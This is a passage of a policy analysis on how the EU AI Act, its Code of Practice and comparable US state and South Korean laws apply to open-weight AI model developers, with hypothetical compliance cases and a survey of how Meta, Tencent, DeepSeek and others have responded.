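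*Article 53*, the main provision in the European Commission's official online text, exempts open-source models from the first two duties, and Article 54 exempts them from the third. Lawmakers made these exemptions because open-source models help research and business, and because a developer that publishes its weights and describes the model's design has already disclosed much of what the documentation would contain. But published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering those two subjects remain.

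Neither reason justifies exempting a developer from safety tests. A dangerous model is no safer because anyone can inspect its weights. The exemption therefore ends when a model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The developer must then provide the documentation it would otherwise have been excused from, and meet the safety duties as well.

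### Which licences qualify

To qualify as open source under the Act, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission thinks a licence fails this test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a user's business passes a certain size. Kimi K3's licence requires such an agreement from large companies that sell access to the model, so on the Commission's reading Moonshot would probably not qualify for the exemption even if the model carried no systemic risk.

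A developer can restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. It can also verify users' identities for security reasons, but it can't discriminate unfairly against users, for example by country of origin.

The developer must not charge for the model itself. It can sell support, extra tools or a premium version, as long as people can still use the free model without buying anything. This suits companies that give away weights to attract customers to their paid services. They can earn a lot of money in Europe and still have to produce only the copyright policy and the training summary, provided the model stays below the systemic-risk tier.

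### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. China's draft export controls set their computing threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The hypothetical model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training would therefore be well under China's threshold but at almost twice the EU's.

Besides the main training run, a developer must count fine-tuning and the computing power used to generate private training data, even data it later threw away. If it builds on another model's weights, it must also count what went into training those, but it doesn't have to count the training of a model that it merely distilled. Suppose a laboratory spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP generating answers with a larger model and 6 × 10^24 training its own model on them. The total is 8 × 10^24, just under the threshold,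 even if training the larger model took 10^26. Distillation could therefore keep a capable model out of the top tier, at least at first.

The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It must also update the threshold as technology changes. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, DeepSeek's claim to have trained a strong model with far less money and computing power than its rivals prompted official discussions in 2025.

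A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the top tier because it falls short of "the most advanced models", a standard that rises as other developers improve theirs. An open-weight developer several months behind the frontier might make that argument in good faith. The Commission would consider the model's test scores and how far it exceeded the threshold. The developer can also argue that its model presents no systemic risk for other reasons, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because the risks would still need managing. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

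The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could therefore learn of a model months before anyone can download it. But unlike a carmaker, which must wait for type approval, the developer doesn't need permission under the Act to publish the model.

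### The Code of Practice and published weights

The Act states the safety duties only in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into more specific steps. Following the code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must show that they comply in another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They may also face more requests for information and access to their models. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code.

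The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it doesn't forbid publishing their weights. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory has to assess the model's risks and send the AI Office a report. The assessment must always cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The signatory can proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it wrote down beforehand. It makes this judgement itself, although the AI Office can challenge it.

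Several of the Code's measures are harder to satisfy with open weights. Safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning, and suit the developer's release plans. A hosted model's filters might meet that standard, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters. As one possible safeguard, the Code suggests staged access, in which the developer at first keeps the weights private. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in much this way, although under its own framework.

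Signatories must also protect their weights from theft until they publish them. They don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because a thief would gain little. The minimum-rule argument therefore applies within the Code, because if a developer in a lenient country publishes a stronger model, signatories can relax the security of their weaker ones.

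### A developer that excludes Europe

The European Commission's guidelines let a developer legally exclude Europeans when it publishes a model, although the strict-market argument relied on the assumption that it couldn't. A developer can avoid being the provider in the EU if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use there, including in products meant for the EU market. The guidelines don't list any technical measures it has to take, such as blocking European internet addresses. A prominent condition in the licence might therefore be enough, even though the developer still can't technically prevent Europeans from downloading the file.

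If a company builds the excluded model into a product and sells it in Europe, the duties still apply, but they fall on that company. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market in this case, so that somebody is responsible for every general-purpose model used there. If the developer had not excluded Europe, it would have remained the model's provider, and the other company would have been responsible only for the product.

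A company that only downloaded the weights could find a provider's duties almost impossible to meet. It would have to summarise training data it had never seen and document a training process it hadn't run. If the model carried systemic risk, the company would also have to test the model and assess the risks. When a company becomes a provider by heavily modifying a model, the Commission requires it to document only its own changes. The guidelines include no such limit for a company that becomes the provider of an excluded model.

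A sensible European company would therefore choose a different model. A developer that wants European companies to build on its work thus has some reason not to exclude Europe, but one that earns nothing from them may prefer to add the condition to its licence. European businesses would then lose a lawful supplier, while somebody running the model at home could keep using it.

Developers that sell hosted access in Europe would find it harder to avoid EU obligations by excluding Europe from their licences. The Commission treats everything a developer makes from one main training run as the same model, including versions it fine-tunes later. Suppose a laboratory sells Europeans a carefully filtered chatbot and posts the underlying weights under a licence that forbids their use in Europe. The chatbot alone puts the model on the EU market, and the laboratory must then manage the model's risks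 throughout its life. It would struggle to argue that it wasn't responsible for the weights it had posted. The guidelines don't discuss this combination, and a court might disagree, but they give the AI Office a basis for judging the paid service partly by what the developer publishes elsewhere.

### A Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company in Beijing trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and posts the weights on Hugging Face in December 2026. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The company has no office or customers in Europe.

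Training the model took 300 times the compute that normally makes a model general-purpose, and the company offers it for download in Europe, so the company is a provider under the Act. The licence would qualify for the open-source exemption, but the training compute is three times the systemic-risk threshold, so the company loses the exemption unless it persuades the Commission that the model doesn't carry systemic risk. It should have notified the Commission when it planned the training run. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, adopt a copyright policy, and complete the documentation, the training summary and the safety work.

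The same model might face no restriction under China's draft rules. It is below the 10^26 threshold, and the company could publish it without a licence if it also had fewer than 2 trillion parameters and ranked outside the top ten, and if none of the special entries on data or malicious code applied.

A firm in Munich then uses the model to build software that ranks job applicants. The Beijing company remains responsible for the model and must tell the firm what the model can and can't do. The Munich firm is responsible for the hiring software, although the Act's duties for such high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. If the Beijing company provides no information, the firm can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for such complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

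A few changes to the facts would give different results:

| What changes | Who is the model's provider in the EU? | What does the provider owe? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The Beijing company | All the duties, including safety |
| Training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission doesn't designate the model | The Beijing company | A copyright policy and a training summary |
| The licence excludes the EU, and the Munich firm sells its software there | The Munich firm | All the duties, including safety |
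| The Munich firm fine-tunes the original model with 10^22 FLOP | The Beijing company | All the duties, including safety |

The last row reflects the Commission's rule of thumb that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third would be 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times what the Munich firm used. Someone could remove the model's refusals with far less compute and post the result without becoming a provider. The Commission chose a high threshold partly because it thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change the risks. That implies the developer should foresee the effects of small ones, including the removal of its safeguards.

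### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and require developers to reduce risks. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. If the company in Beijing had a turnover of €100 million, it could be fined up to 15 per cent of that.

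The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler is a partner at a firm that represents AI developers in the EU. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission didn't name them. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the questions, which were mostly about safety and copyright, as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

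Some of the companies in Asia may well publish their weights, but no public report of an investigation, order or fine against an open-weight developer had appeared by early December. The follow-up questions that became public went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission asked both companies how many recent safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed since. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of a case against an open-weight developer is weak evidence of whether the AI Office would bring one.

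The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers if those fail. It also has few staff for this work. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. By either count, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request in August.

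The office depends heavily on what developers report about themselves. An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, summarised by Uuk, urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Europrospects makes a similar criticism and adds that developers also declare their own open-source status. That status is easy to check, because anyone can read the licence. Published weights also help officials check the claims about computing power and test results. Officials can count a model's parameters from the file and work out how many of them it uses for each token. To estimate the training compute, they would still need to know how much data the developer used, which the file doesn't record. But they could test the model themselves and designate it based on its capabilities.

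### What an order could achieve

If the company in Beijing ignored every letter, the AI Office could fine it and order it to withdraw the model. The company could comply with the order by deleting its Hugging Face page, but as with WizardLM 2, other people would keep their copies and could post them again. The fine would also be difficult to collect, because Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce a foreign regulator's penalty and the company has nothing in Europe to seize. Appointing the required representative would give the AI Office someone to write to, but wouldn't by itself give it access to any of the company's money.

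The AI Office has a better chance of influencing a release before the weights are uploaded. If the developer notifies it early, it can ask for test results while the weights are still private. However, the legal position before release is less settled. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that the break-in at Hugging Face in July fell into a grey area because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines support that warning in some cases. They count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

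An order could still influence lawful businesses after the model is uploaded. A bank might choose another model, and a European cloud company might stop offering this one, without waiting for the developer to respond.

The company would have more financial reason to comply if it had European customers. Suppose complying with the Act costs it €4 million, it earns €35 million a year from hosted access in Europe, and the largest fine is €15 million. If the AI Office could collect the fine and shut the company out for a year, ignoring the Act would put €50 million at risk. Complying would then be cheaper if the company put the chance of that outcome above 8 per cent. With no European income or assets, it would have almost nothing at risk, and even certain enforcement wouldn't give it a financial reason to spend the €4 million.

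## How open-weight developers have responded to strict markets

Developers of open-weight models have had to decide what to do about EU law. They can publish a model worldwide that meets the EU's rules, keep the weights private, exclude the EU in the licence, or publish without visibly responding to the rules. Keeping the weights private worldwide because of EU law would be the most drastic choice, and there is no well-known case of it. Developers have tried the other three, and Meta and Tencent have each switched from one to another.

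| Developer | Open-weight models | Response to EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Multimodal Llama models, 2024 and 2025 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Published worldwide, with an EU training summary |
| Tencent | Several Hunyuan models, 2024 and 2025 | Licence excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea |
| Tencent | Hy3, July 2026 | Published worldwide, with an EU training summary |
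| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3, Devstral 2 and others | Signed the Code of Practice, summaries for some models |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Signed the Code of Practice, no known summary for this model |
| DeepSeek | V4, April 2026 | Published worldwide, with a summary, Code unsigned |
| Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot AI | Qwen, GLM, Kimi | Published worldwide, no known summary, Code unsigned |

### Meta's exclusion of European developers

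In July 2024 Meta said it would soon release a multimodal Llama model, which could handle images, audio and video as well as text, but would not offer it in the EU. A spokesperson blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024).

Meta published the Llama 3.2 weights on 25 September 2024 but restricted their use in the EU through the license. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) let anyone use the text-only models but gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal ones. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* repeated the condition in April 2025.

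The exclusion was narrower than Meta's announcement suggested. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU can build a product on these models, even using staff in its EU office, and sell it to Europeans. So a Californian company could have engineers in Paris build a photo app on Llama 4 and sell it to Parisians, which a Paris start-up couldn't do. The terms would probably fail the European Commission's later test for excluding Europe, because they allow products meant for the EU market.

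IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* infers that the AI Act was the reason for the exclusion. Meta's other releases are hard to reconcile with that explanation. The Act's duties for general-purpose models also cover text-only models, and they didn't begin until August 2025. In the same month that Meta announced it would withhold multimodal models from the EU, it released the text-only Llama 3.1 405B there. Training that model had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the Act's systemic-risk threshold. If Meta had mainly feared the Act's safety duties, it would have had good reason to withhold that model too.

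Privacy law explains the choice somewhat better. OraCore's *5 things to know about Meta's Llama 3 rollout*, a minor source, reports that Meta was also concerned about the GDPR and had paused plans to train its models on public posts by adults in the EU. Training on photographs means using pictures of identifiable people, which may have worried Meta's lawyers more than text did.

Meta was also lobbying the EU. Days before the release of Llama 3.2, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of other large companies published an open letter urging the EU to clarify its rules on AI and data. The exclusion hurt European developers, though not European consumers, and so gave those developers a reason to press for clearer rules too. This was useful to Meta even if its legal worries were sincere.

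Meta then dropped the approach with Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters. It released the model on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits. The timing fits Meta's earlier complaint about unpredictability, since by then it knew more about what the EU would require. Apache 2.0 also makes it easier to qualify for the Act's open-source exemption than the Llama licences did, because those have special terms for very large companies.

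Competition probably mattered too, since a model that European companies can't build on competes poorly with Chinese models that they can use. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes an essay that Zuckerberg published with the release. He presented Meta's open models as America's answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot and urged Washington to support such efforts. Meta also plans to publish the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2.

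### Tencent's broader exclusion

The Chinese company Tencent went further than Meta. It excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the licence of its video generator HunyuanVideo in December 2024, and did the same with a 3D model in June 2025. Its September 2025 licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0 prohibits anyone from using the model, or distributing or displaying its outputs, in those places (Tencent, 2025). Read literally, this stops a designer in Brazil from sending a client in Spain a picture made with the model. But Tencent claims no rights in users' outputs in the same licence, so it is unclear how the company could enforce the ban on distributing or displaying them.

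Tencent's licence gives no reason for excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea. The AI Act can't explain all of the exclusion, because the UK had no comparable law on general-purpose models. All three places have strict data protection law, so Tencent may have worried more about personal data in its training material than about AI rules. It may also have copied the clause from one licence to the next.

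Tencent changed course before Meta did. The April 2026 preview of its language model Hy3 still had geographical limits, but the full version, released on 6 July (Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*), came out under Apache 2.0. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the earlier limits had hindered adoption. On Tencent's Hugging Face page, a user in the EU thanked the company for listening to feedback. Tencent's cloud business has since worked with partners, including the South Korean e-commerce company Cafe24, to sell access to Hy3.

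Both companies stopped excluding Europeans within about five weeks of each other, just as the Commission was gaining its enforcement powers. This counts against the idea that stricter enforcement drives open-weight developers out of the market. It doesn't show that the EU's duties are harmless, because very few of them may apply to the models the companies came back with.

The rule of thumb for training compute gives a rough idea of how little. Dividing the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP by six times the parameters a model uses for each token gives the amount of training data that would take it over the line:

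| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy3 | 21 billion | 79 trillion |
| Meta Muse Glimmer | At most 30 billion | At least 56 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion |

Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models on about 40 trillion tokens. Hy3 and Muse Glimmer are therefore probably below the threshold, though fine-tuning and private synthetic data also count towards it. If they are below it and the Commission doesn't designate them, the two companies need a copyright policy and a training summary. Neither would cost much compared with losing European users.

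### Whether exclusion keeps a model out of Europe

Besides adding a clause to its terms, Meta put a barrier on the Hugging Face download pages for Llama 3.2, with a notice that it had disallowed access in the EU, as Durner recorded at the time in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. The barrier would have stopped a casual user from downloading the file there, but it couldn't stop someone outside Europe from passing on a copy.

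Together (through OpenRouter), Groq and Fireworks offered hosted access to Llama 4 as soon as it came out, according to Durner's *Llama 4 released*. Durner first thought European use was unrestricted, then corrected himself after reading the acceptable use policy, which suggests that a developer could easily miss the restriction. It is unknown whether these hosts turned away European developers.

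Copies of Tencent's excluded models are also easy to find. Hugging Face users have reposted Hunyuan 3D 2.0 along with Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025), and another site hosts Hunyuan 3D 2.1 with Tencent's exclusion at the top of the licence. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* entry links to the weights of a Tencent language model. Europeans could therefore have obtained the models, but the existence of these copies doesn't show how many did.

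Some people took the terms seriously. In *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan asked other users of an image-generation tool whether someone living in the EU could post or sell videos made with HunyuanVideo, or should avoid using it. Arunderan also repeated a rumour that a well-known reviewer had taken down a video because of the licence. An amateur who worries about this may be more careful than the average user, and a company with a legal department would probably be even more careful.

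There is little direct evidence of what businesses did. Outsiders usually can't tell which model a company runs on its own servers, and Tencent's licence requires all disputes, including its own claims, to be heard in Hong Kong.

Businesses had little need to take the risk, because other developers offered comparable models without such terms. *欧盟AI法案强制执行 中国大模型企业集体缺席透明度准则签署* (Zhang, 2026) describes European companies moving work to DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM. Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into software for managing products from design to disposal. The Estonian company Floxy reportedly cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it switched to DeepSeek-V3. EU agencies are also trying Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

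An exclusion clause therefore seems to move customers who follow the licence to another developer's model, while anyone who ignores the licence can still get the restricted one. That makes it a poor way to protect Europeans. It may still protect the developer, if a regulator or court accepts that the developer never offered the model in Europe.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice is the most public way for a developer to accept the rules. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the full code.

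| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Nvidia, Tencent, Z.ai |

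In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI said later that month that parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter overreached.

The Commission is right that most of the relevant developers have signed, if each company counts equally. Signatories make up a smaller share if companies are weighted by the quality of their open-weight models, because the leading Chinese developers publish most of the strongest ones and none of them has signed.

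They may never have considered signing, so their absence from the list isn't necessarily a refusal. They were also missing from a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which Zhang reports about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. Meta had signed this one, and Lenovo was the only Chinese company Zhang found among the signatories. Zhang suggests that Chinese developers face a dilemma, because signing could help them expand in Europe but might lead Beijing to restrict exports of their weights. Nothing since then has supported this suggestion. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their Chinese registrations in October and have also published training summaries for the EU.

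### Training summaries since enforcement began

The training data summary is the easiest duty for outsiders to check, because every developer, including those of open-source models, must publish one. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin look for and grade these summaries. In the months before enforcement, they had found summaries from only four developers, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*.

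By 7 August 2026, developers had published 39 summaries of their models' training data, and MiniMax was the only Chinese developer that had published one (AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). At the start of December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, including some from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

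The threat of fines probably caused much of this increase. The duty had applied to new models for a year, but many of the summaries appeared only around when the Commission could start fining developers without one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), for example, is a first version dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The researchers found summaries very hard to locate, so some of the increase may come from older ones they found late.

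Anyone in the world can read these documents, so this is a modest de facto Brussels effect, and it has reached Chinese open-weight developers that never signed the Code.

However, many of the summaries contain little information. The lab gave Muse Glimmer's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gave DeepSeek-V4's summary a D+ for both. In August it complained that no developer had named the specific websites it collected data from, although developers are asked for them in the official template. These grades are the researchers', and the AI Office could accept a summary that they graded poorly. Some small developers did much better. The Swiss AI Initiative got an A and an A+ for the summary of its open model Apertus.

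Signing the Code is a poor guide to whether a developer has published its summaries. The Swiss AI Initiative hasn't signed. OpenAI has, but the lab could find no summary for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the duty began. The lab also couldn't find summaries for Mistral's coding models Devstral 2 and Devstral Small, though it found them for several other Mistral models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* makes the same complaint about three signatories. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and a developer doesn't always need a separate summary for a model adapted from an earlier one.

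### DeepSeek and the developers with no visible response

DeepSeek published a short technical document with V4 in April 2026. Its headings, such as "Technical means for model integration", closely follow the documentation form that comes with the EU's Code of Practice. DeepSeek doesn't mention EU law in the document (DeepSeek, 2026), but it seems to have had the form in mind.

The document leaves out the training compute and the amount of training data, so it's unclear from the document whether V4-Pro was trained on more than the 34 trillion tokens that would put it in the systemic-risk tier. If V4-Pro is below that threshold, DeepSeek's open-source licence would probably have excused the company from writing the document. If the model is in the systemic-risk tier, DeepSeek must also provide safety tests, a risk assessment and a representative in the EU, none of which appears in the document.

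DeepSeek's account of its training data is also existing text placed under European headings. It repeats, almost word for word, statements that Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quoted in December 2025 and gave a score of zero for explaining how the company acquires data.

Regulators have had more success with DeepSeek's app. Italy blocked it in early 2025 over privacy, and DeepSeek named an EU representative under the GDPR that May, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). South Korea's privacy regulator negotiated changes, and the service resumed within ten weeks. DeepSeek had users to lose in both markets and eventually met at least some of the regulators' demands. Those demands concerned the hosted service, and people in both countries could download DeepSeek's weights throughout.

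Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have shown the least response. None has signed the Code, and the Dublin researchers list no summary for any of them. The researchers don't list the companies' models as missing a summary either, so they may not have finished checking. But in August the researchers named Alibaba and Moonshot's Kimi K3 when complaining that few Chinese developers had published anything. The companies may have written to the AI Office privately or appointed representatives without announcing it.

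Alibaba fits the strict-market view least well of the three. It sells cloud services in Europe and partners with Siemens, so it has European income that a regulator could threaten. If it has ignored the Act, the risk to that income hasn't been enough to make it comply in the first four months of enforcement. Moonshot and Z.ai may have much less to lose in Europe.

### Whether any rule has changed the weights

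The clearest evidence of a Brussels effect on open-weight release would be a developer that changed its weights or pre-release tests for users everywhere because of a strict market's rule. None of the developers discussed here has publicly attributed such a change to the AI Act, and added paperwork alone would not count as a Brussels effect.

OpenAI's safety testing comes closest to a response to European rules. In July 2025 it postponed the release of gpt-oss to run more safety tests, and that same month it announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice. It also fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous someone else could make it in biology and hacking, which is much the sort of misuse the Code asks developers to consider. But OpenAI presented the tests as part of its own safety framework, which it first wrote in 2023, so it might well have run them without any European law.

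A year later, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). A company can show that its existing tests satisfy a rule without adding new ones. The AI Office may know more because signatories send it their safety reports, but outsiders can't see whether a developer changed its tests for its report.

European privacy law may already have affected the weights of Meta's Llama 4. Meta lists public Facebook and Instagram posts among the model's training data. In June 2024 it paused its plan to train on such posts from adults in the EU, and it didn't go ahead until May 2025, after Llama 4's release. The model therefore probably learned from Americans' posts but not from Europeans'. If so, the EU's rule affected the model that everyone downloaded. This wasn't a Brussels effect, though, because Meta didn't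 extend the protection to people outside the EU.

The best-documented case of a government's rule shaping published weights comes from China. Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and people who downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 found that it avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or gave the official line. The American company Perplexity retrained the model to remove this behaviour and published the new weights that February. The rule affected users abroad because it applied to the developer at home, so China didn't need to threaten anyone's access to its market.

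## Whether governments are copying strict AI rules or loosening their own

A developer that earns too little in Europe to justify obeying EU rules might still obey them if enough other governments adopted the same rules, because it would otherwise risk losing sales in several markets. Since 2024, South Korea and three American states have passed laws with safety duties for developers of the most powerful models. Over the same period, the EU has postponed part of the AI Act, and the US federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI models at all.

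### How the new laws compare with the EU's

South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 53 both took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
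|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers safety duties | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, plus other criteria |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 | Results go to the government |
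| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | None in the Act |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit, from 2028 | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

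The EU's threshold is a tenth of the others, so its law covers many more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, used Epoch AI's estimates for May 2026, which showed three models above 10^26 FLOP, all from OpenAI or xAI, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the true numbers may be higher.

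EU law also covers more kinds of harm. The three states address catastrophic risk, which they define as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must also consider large-scale manipulation, and the incidents they report include violations of fundamental rights.

The states require more than the EU in other ways. California's SB 53 makes developers publish information that the EU mostly requires them to send to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out when the bill passed. Illinois's audits are stricter than anything in the AI Act itself. A developer above all the thresholds can't comply with all of these laws by following EU law alone.

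### What the laws say about published weights

None of these laws forbids developers from publishing weights. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which plainly covers an upload to Hugging Face. A developer above the compute threshold must therefore publish a basic report on the model by the time it uploads the weights, and one also above the revenue threshold must add a summary of its risk assessments. The definitions don't exempt open source. New York's and Illinois's laws closely follow these definitions, and South Korea's safety duty doesn't mention open weights.

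SB 53 is stricter than the EU's Code in one small respect. Under the Code, a developer can relax the security of its weights if a more capable model is already public. Under SB 53, a developer can disregard the danger of information its model provides if people can easily find the same information elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. So the developer can cite a chemistry textbook, but not an open-weight model published in a more lenient country.

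Few open-weight developers will be affected, because their models fall below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek would have had to train V4-Pro on about 340 trillion tokens to reach it, more than eight times as many as Meta used for one of its Llama 4 models. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which include most open-weight developers, but it acknowledged that their models might one day need a law too.

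The hypothetical company in Beijing that trained its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have safety duties in the EU but none in California, New York, Illinois or South Korea. The laws in those four places therefore give such a developer no added reason to follow the EU's rules.

### Who copied whom

Two governments can end up with similar laws because both copied a third or consulted the same people. CSIS traces the 10^26 threshold to an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. EU negotiators used the order as a benchmark but settled on a lower, and therefore stricter, number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, yet the American states kept its threshold, and South Korea and China's draft export controls use the same figure. Anyone drafting a law after 2024 could choose between the American and European thresholds, and all of these governments used the American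 figure. The Asian governments may have arrived at it independently, since it is a round number.

The best evidence of direct copying is in New York. Earlier versions of the RAISE Act had four provisions that the final law lacks. They required outside audits, protected whistleblowers, covered some cheaper models distilled from larger ones, and forbade developers to deploy models that posed too great a risk. The last of these could have stopped an open-weight release. The legislature passed its bill in June 2025, but New York's governor can negotiate changes before signing, as KPMG explains. By the time Kathy Hochul signed in December, California had enacted SB 53. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, writes that Hochul's changes brought the law closer to California's.

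Copying therefore made New York's law weaker. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which a law that industry had accepted became the default for other states. New York might have dropped the provisions anyway, since companies had fought the audits and Trump had signed an order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the bill. But she kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's.

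Illinois copied the same template. Its law has nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds, but also requires yearly independent audits.

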